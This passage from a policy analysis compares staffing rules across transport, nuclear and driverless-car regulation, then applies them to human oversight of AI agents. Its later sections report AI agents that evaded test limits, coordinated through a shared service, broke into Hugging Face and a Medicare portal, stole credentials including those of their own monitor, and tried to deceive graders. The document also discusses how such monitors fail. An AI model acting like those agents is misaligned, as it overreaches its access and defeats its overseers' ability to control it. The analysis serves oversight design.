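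Funding alone does not make a finding wrong. Interviewees across the industry criticised the international limits on working hours, and only a few shipowners' organisations disagreed. Port inspectors, who gain no jobs from larger crews, admitted that they rarely check whether records of working hours are accurate. Their admission is more convincing than a union's complaint or a shipowner's denial because it reflects badly on them.

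It can be hard to tell whether a union's position on staffing reflects concern for safety or for jobs. Pilot unions fought to keep a flight engineer as the third person in the cockpit, which meant more jobs, but criticised the practice of bringing in a flight attendant when one pilot left, which created none. Both positions fit a concern only for jobs, but they also fit a concern for safety, since a flight engineer can help in an emergency in ways that a flight attendant cannot.

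Employers have an advantage because they usually hold the data, and both driverless-car companies and aircraft manufacturers have withheld some of it. Companies can have legitimate reasons for confidentiality, but a regulator should not treat missing data as evidence that fewer people would be safe. NuScale, by contrast, published the analysis and test results for its three-person crew, which gave independent experts something specific to criticise.

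### Counting people and testing performance

An inspector can count a crew on an ordinary day, but often can't tell whether the staff could clear 100 stalled cars until that many stall. Performance duties are closer to what the public wants, although in practice regulators tend to enforce them after someone has suffered from a failure.

Even a rule that sets a minimum number of staff needs careful wording, such as the "active duty" that German investigators specified after the Überlingen collision. A requirement for "sufficient" staff covers more situations than a number does, but an inspector cannot tell at a glance whether an operator has met it.

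Having enough staff does not guarantee that they are alert, but having too few can make exhaustion unavoidable. On some ships, two officers alternate six hours on watch with six hours off, so each stands watch for 12 hours a day. International rules allow a working day of up to 14 hours, which leaves each officer only two hours for cargo, drills and paperwork. A third officer would cut each person's watch to eight hours a day.

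Limiting hours directly has not solved this problem. Crews must keep records of work and rest, and Baumler and colleagues found that crews widely alter them to make them comply. Of 20 seafarers they interviewed, 17 blamed this on having too few crew. Participants also said that much of the record-keeping software encourages the practice. Inspectors routinely check the watch schedule and the rest records, so a ship with an exhausted crew can pass if its paperwork is in order.

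Baumler and colleagues recommend comparing the rest records with other evidence of what the crew was doing, which could help inspectors catch more of this. Inspectors can also ask the crew to demonstrate required equipment, and the Bahamas Maritime Authority warns that unfamiliarity with it may now support detaining the ship. A demonstration tests skill before an accident happens, although a crew that performs well in front of an inspector may do worse when tired and unobserved at night.

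Regulators can test many performance duties with unannounced checks, such as a call to a driverless-car company's emergency line. If a regulator has no practical way to run such a test, a headcount is the better rule because inspectors can enforce it regularly, even though it is less precise.

Penalties also affect how often inspectors act. Detaining a ship is expensive and goes on its record, so an inspector may hesitate to detain one because its crew lost a few hours of sleep. Baumler and colleagues suggest delaying the ship until the crew has rested, without recording a detention. California made a similar change for driverless cars when it let its regulator restrict a fleet instead of suspending the company's whole permit.

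### Who has to prove that fewer people are enough

The side that has to prove its case usually loses when nobody has good data. American railroads have to prove that a one-person crew is as safe as a two-person crew, and reactor companies have to justify a small control-room crew. Under California's driverless-car law, by contrast, a company chooses how many remote assistants to employ, and the regulator generally has to find a failure before it can restrict the fleet.

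Requiring the operator to justify an exception works best when the operator has a realistic way to do so. NuScale could simulate its worst accidents, but a railroad has no comparable way to test for rare disasters. If nobody can collect the evidence an exception requires, the rule is effectively a ban, so a regulator that wants to allow exceptions should state what kind of evidence it would accept.

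An exception can also protect a rule from legal challenge without changing much in practice. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Eleventh Circuit discounted the railroads' predicted wage costs partly because the agency might approve some one-person crews. If the agency approves very few such crews, the railroads will still pay most of the costs that the court discounted.

### Relaxing a rule as technology improves

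Crews have shrunk for more than a century as machines improved. When the National Academies studied larger American ships, they sailed abroad with about 20 people, while many modern foreign ships had crews in the low to middle teens. Over roughly the same period, airliners lost their flight engineers and trains lost most of their crews.

When a rule fixes the number of staff, any reduction is public because someone must change the law or win an exemption. Ship certificates allow reductions one vessel at a time, so a well-automated ship can sail with fewer people without waiting for an international agreement. However, crews across an industry can also shrink without anyone deciding that they should.

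Staffing reductions are harder to reverse than to make. Manufacturers stop building a workstation for a position that has been cut, and modern airliners, for example, have no flight engineer's panel. Uber restored its second test operator, but only after a death and while it was running a very small fleet.

Approvals would be easier to reverse if they had to be renewed regularly. The autonomous ships code provides for annual surveys of the ship and its remote centre, and a company that changes the software or the way the ship operates should repeat the relevant part of its risk assessment. The annual reports on specially approved one-person trains could also make reversal easier if the American agency were willing to withdraw an approval that the data no longer supported.

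### When the required person is missing

Staff fall ill or resign, so every staffing minimum needs a rule for what happens when it isn't met. This is easiest when stopping harms nobody. For example, a stadium can wait to act on a face match until a second person is free to check it.

A service is harder to stop when people depend on it, as they do on a hospital or a control tower, so those in charge tend to keep it running with fewer staff. A rule can counter this by setting a limit in advance on how long they may do so, such as the two hours in American reactor licences. Reducing the work is often better than stopping or carrying on as normal, but somebody needs the authority to order it. The staff who wanted fewer arrivals at Washington did not have that authority.

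Driverless machines cannot always stop without causing harm. A ship in open water may be able to drop anchor or hold its position while it waits for a remote master, but a car that stops in front of a fire engine creates an emergency. The autonomous ships code requires designers to examine the risks of each fallback state before the ship sails, including the danger to other vessels. A company that relies on its machines stopping whenever its staff are overwhelmed should also have to examine the risks in every place where they might stop.

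## AI agents: what a minimum crew could and could not do

Companies that build advanced AI now run thousands of AI agents at once, many of them copies of the same model. The main laws and codes on advanced AI do not state how many people must be on duty while those agents work. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have described their own arrangements. A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tested one of those arrangements.

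### What the rules require today

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, comes closest to a staffing duty. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for managing the most serious risks and to give the people responsible enough resources, including staff. Signing is voluntary, and each company decides how many people are enough. American rules for new nuclear reactors are just as vague about numbers, but the regulator must approve a staffing plan before the plant can run.

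A California proposal, SB 833, is more specific about what people must do. As Htin describes it, the bill would require people to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve its actions before it carried them out. One overworked employee could meet this requirement, because it only calls for a human in that role.

State laws on the most advanced models mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

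Of these, only the California proposal clearly requires someone to watch agents while they run. The AI Act's two-person check applies to face matches, so it does not cover agents that write software or search networks.

### What the companies do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how the company monitors them. Automated software checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system looks for problems that develop more slowly, including across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

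OpenAI changed how it monitors its models and responds to alerts after the July break-in. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes software that reads the models' actions and their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The software should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it pages them at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

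This is a response-capacity rule that OpenAI has imposed on itself. The automatic stop would work much like the alerter on a locomotive. OpenAI could weaken or drop the rule without breaking any of the laws above.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the answers. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents took part in the wider exchange of messages behind the attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

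| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on a shared internal service and reached the internet | An internal team observed some of this |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and let testing resume |
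| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16 and 17 July | Continued to run | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |

More people on duty would probably not have noticed much sooner, because people had already noticed in May. The difficulty was in combining what different people knew. On 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board. On 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not grasp what it meant, even though their responders had just discovered that agents controlled the service. Adding a person to either group would have given OpenAI another employee with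 only part of the information.

Someone deciding whether to restart the tests on 7 July needed to see the May observation, the June alert and the July takeover together. Each alone could be mistaken for a quirk of the test, but together they showed that agents kept finding ways around their limits and were telling one another how. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do it; of the two, the staff on 27 June seem to have had the control.

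IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the break-in mainly as a failure to act on warnings, and the timeline supports this. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Why the on-call staff let the test continue is less clear, because OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The most important staffing decision came ten days before that period began, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

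#### Weekends and hours

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, and the attack began on a Saturday. The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC, about 5 a.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Agents can therefore cause serious trouble when most offices are empty, which is an argument for requiring somebody to be on duty. Three dates prove little, however, and OpenAI does not blame thin weekend staffing.

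Response time mattered on 19 July. By 14:43 UTC, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. In the first hours of the next day, responders were still removing administrator accounts that the agents had created. Under the present 30-minute rule, staff would have paused the test about two hours before the agents got those secrets, unless they had been able to clear the alert.

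Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had shut down all known work involving that family of models by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Even a person with full authority to stop a model cannot stop a copy that nobody has listed. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests by type of agent or task, and an inspector could usefully ask for a demonstration.

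#### Would the new monitoring have worked?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the models wrote openly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the software that graded them, and the attempts OpenAI found did not alter the logs its monitors read. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after the fact, when it knew what to look for, and an alert had already reached people on 27 June without stopping anything.

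The new duty to pause matters more than the earlier page because staff now need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. The American crew rule likewise puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to run with less protection.

An employee who checked the test's tasks before any agent ran might have prevented much of the trouble. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. Removing every unsolved task would also remove the hardest legitimate ones, so the employee would have had to examine them individually. This work would not count towards a minimum number of people watching agents.

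Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

#### The Medicare portal

Agents also accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, in June 2026. OpenAI did not learn of it until August, so the number of people on shift that night probably mattered less than whether anyone later reviewed the records.

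To catch it live, a person on duty in June would have had to notice that an agent had connected to a government site and know that its task gave it no reason to. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many tasks over days or weeks. They add a compliance layer that enforces legal duties. If a rule counted only the people watching live, a company would get no credit for investigators who search old logs, and might be encouraged to move them onto the live shift.

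### The arithmetic of 30,000 agents

California legislators considered requiring one remote worker for every five driverless taxis. At that ratio, Anthropic would need 6,000 people on duty to watch the 30,000 agents on one internal platform. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so staffing each post around the clock takes 4.2 employees. Anthropic would therefore need about 25,000 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

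Even those people could not check every decision. If all of August's billion decisions came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. An employee with five agents would face a new decision every 16 seconds, all shift. Participants in the Coventry experiment with driverless cars took 13 seconds to respond to a possible problem, but they got one only about every two minutes.

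The number of staff needed depends far more on what they review than on how many agents are running. The table uses assumed times of 30 seconds to approve an action and ten minutes to read a transcript or review a blocked action.

| What people would do | People on duty | Employees for round-the-clock cover |
|---|---|---|
| Watch five agents each | 6,000 | About 25,000 |
| Approve every action | About 11,200 | About 47,000 |
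| Read every transcript the software flags | About 100 | About 420 |
| Review every action the software blocks | About 5 | About 20 |
| Read 50 transcripts a week, as now | Less than 1 | 1 |

A large company could therefore have people read every flagged transcript. Today, software filters out 1,999 of every 2,000 before a person sees them. The software may be right nearly every time, but people can check this only by reading some of the transcripts it filters out.

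These averages also assume that alerts arrive steadily. When copies of one model are given the same broken task, they may all misbehave at once, and a team of 100 could get a week's worth of transcripts in an afternoon.

### When software does the watching

Only software could review a billion decisions a month before they take effect, and it does not become less thorough as it goes. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer, which it already offers to customers, on runs from the break-in. These preliminary tests found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. A human crew of any affordable size would have read only a small part of those runs.

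A monitor built from the same model as the agents, or trained on similar data, is not independent of them and may approve their bad plans. Anthropic's figure of one blocked decision in 47,000 could mean that its agents rarely commit violations or that its monitor misses most of them. People could test this by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor catches.

Reading unflagged transcripts at random has limited value for finding rare problems. If one in 10,000 contains something serious, staff who read 1,000 a week would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one in any given week.

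Agents can also attack the monitor. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to its monitoring tool. When a monitor runs on the same network as the agents it watches, one break-in can disable both. OpenAI now argues that security controls must overlap and be independent. People add some independence because an agent can't rewrite their memory of last week's alert, although they depend on software to show them what happened.

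#### Copies that learn from one another

Two pilots trained by the same airline may share a misunderstanding, but copies of a model share all their training, so a habit that training rewarded appears in every copy. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the attack.

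The agents also shared what they found. One found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could use them. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. A person assigned to five agents might see nothing unusual in their runs, even while those agents were passing dangerous information to thousands of others. Someone has to watch the shared services as well as the individual agents.

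#### People who can still tell

Reviewers also need to understand the work. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work. Employees who do less of the work themselves may gradually become worse at judging it, and new employees may never learn how. This is a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet measured the loss among AI developers.

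Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If review takes one day of a ten-day project and AI reduces the other nine days to one, review goes from a tenth of the project to half of it. Managers then have an obvious reason to shorten the review or hand it to software.

Htin makes a more basic objection. If a hospital uses AI because it detects patterns that doctors cannot, a doctor cannot verify its answers. Reviewers may likewise be unable to check an agent's most advanced research, but they don't need to understand that research to see that the agent has logged into another company's servers without permission. Human reviewers are likely to remain useful for longer at enforcing limits on what agents may access than at checking the quality of their work.

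### A fixed crew with authority to stop

A law could require a company to have at least two qualified people on duty whenever it runs advanced agents, with authority to halt any agent without asking a manager. This would cost very little, since staffing two posts around the clock takes eight or nine employees. Inspectors could verify compliance by checking the roster and telephoning the crew at three in the morning. The law would also settle in advance who decides whether to halt an agent. OpenAI is still clarifying who decides in cases of misaligned behaviour.

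The events of 27 June are the best argument against relying on a minimum crew. The people on call investigated and let the test run. A headcount requirement would not have changed their view that stopping was unnecessary. Two people also can't know what 30,000 agents are doing, so they would depend on monitoring software to know when to act.

The crew is still worth requiring because someone has to answer the alerts. The law would need to protect employees who stop a run that turns out to have been harmless. Otherwise they will face the consequences of a false alarm immediately, while the harm from letting a run continue may fall on another company two weeks later.

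### A ratio of people to agents

A ratio is attractive because a company could not add agents without paying for more supervision. Some people who want AI development to slow down might see the expense as an advantage. A ratio would also create a reserve of trained staff in case many agents fail at once.

But an agent is a poor unit to count. OpenAI's models can launch smaller agents to share a task, so one agent may become six within hours. A company could also satisfy a ratio by running fewer, larger agents that do the same work. An agent correcting spelling would need as many watchers as one searching for security flaws. And at 16 seconds per decision, a company meeting a one-to-five ratio would pay thousands of people who still wouldn't have time to think.

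Basing the number of staff on the number of alerts would fit the workload better, but it would also reward a company for making its monitor less sensitive, since fewer alerts would mean fewer employees. A regulator could accept such a ratio only if it also tested the monitor with planted violations.

Because software does most of the monitoring, a rule could instead require companies to reserve a share of their computing power for safety work. Anthropic devoted roughly 6 per cent of its AI research computing to safety during one week of July, and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* adds that the company counted conservatively. But "safety work" is a broad label, and a company could use the required share for research without reviewing any more transcripts.

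### A deadline for responding

A response-time rule suits agents better than most machines because pausing them is usually safe. Pausing a research agent only delays a project, whereas an airliner in flight can't stop until it lands. The law could adopt OpenAI's own standard, a pause after 30 minutes unless staff can show that the alert is false, with an automatic stop if nobody answers. Regulators could test compliance by planting a violation without warning and timing the response.

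Agents can nonetheless do a lot in 30 minutes. At the pace of Anthropic's agents, 1,200 of them would make about 27,000 decisions while staff considered one alert. The alert may also take up to 30 minutes to reach staff. The deadline doesn't cover activity that never raises an alert, and staff who get many false alarms may learn to meet it by simply dismissing alerts.

For the most serious violations, software should pause the agents first and people should decide whether to restart them. False alarms would waste computing time, which a developer can tolerate during testing. Pausing first would not suit an agent that helps run a hospital or a power grid, where the pause could cause harm. Like a crewless ship, such an agent would need a safe fallback before its operator switched it on.

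### A tested staffing plan

NuScale won approval for a three-person reactor crew by showing how the crew performed in simulated accidents. An AI developer could similarly propose a crew and the monitoring software it relies on, then have the crew tested in drills. The Hugging Face case would make a good drill. Examiners could give a crew the alerts of 27 June, with the May observation buried in an old report, and see whether anyone found it and stopped the test.

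This is the only form of rule that would measure whether people and software together catch anything. Its main problem is that the system keeps changing. NuScale's reactors will work the same way next year, whereas a new model may fail in ways that no drill covered. Langer and colleagues ask how often to repeat such tests, whether after each software update or each change of staff.

The pace of development makes that question harder. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had access to internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic cut a lot from the published version, and one of its founders acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check. A regulator approving a staffing plan would need to see the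 unredacted evidence.

Approval could lapse whenever a developer switched to a more capable model or gave its agents new tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes metrics for whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up with its automation. Such metrics could trigger a new test before an annual review would. OpenAI has said it will regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, which could be used to design realistic drills.

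### Two people for irreversible actions

Some agent actions, such as deleting the only backup of a database or publishing software that thousands of people will install, deserve a slower check because nobody can undo them. Requiring two people to approve such actions would protect against a careless reviewer and an employee who wants to misuse the agent. The work is manageable if few actions need approval. If one decision in 10,000 needed it and each person took five minutes per decision, a company on Anthropic's scale would need about 22 people on duty.

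However, OpenAI's agents did not ask permission to enter Hugging Face. They got there in many steps, starting with notes on a shared service that looked harmless. An approval rule works only where a technical barrier blocks unapproved actions, and the agents had already got past several barriers. The two people could also start approving requests without properly checking them, especially where review is already the bottleneck. If both see the same summary written by the agent, they may both believe it.

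Approval is a good rule for known, dangerous actions that are reliably blocked without it, such as a payment that a bank will not process without two separate codes. The approvers should see the actual change, and each should decide before learning the other's answer. Approval offers little protection from an agent that finds a route nobody thought to block.

### Fewer agents when staff are short

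Airports cut arrivals when controllers can't handle the traffic, and California can reduce the size of a driverless fleet. A developer could likewise limit the number of agents whenever it lacks the staff to supervise them. This would be easier than closing airspace, because most agents can wait in a queue without endangering anyone. The limit would also give managers a direct reason to fill empty posts.

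The weakness of a cap on agents is that danger does not rise in proportion to their number. One agent found the 14 sets of login details, and cutting the total from 1,200 to 600 might not have stopped it. Companies also sell agents to customers who rely on them, so a sudden cap could interrupt services well outside the developer's own company. A developer that obeys a cap may also fall behind one in a country without it.

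Basing the cap on unfinished work would avoid some of this. If serious alerts had waited too long for human review, the company would start no new high-risk agents until staff had dealt with them. Agents with no access to the internet or shared services could continue, provided someone had tested that they had no such access. The test is needed because a company can be wrong about this, as OpenAI was in July when it believed its agents were isolated.
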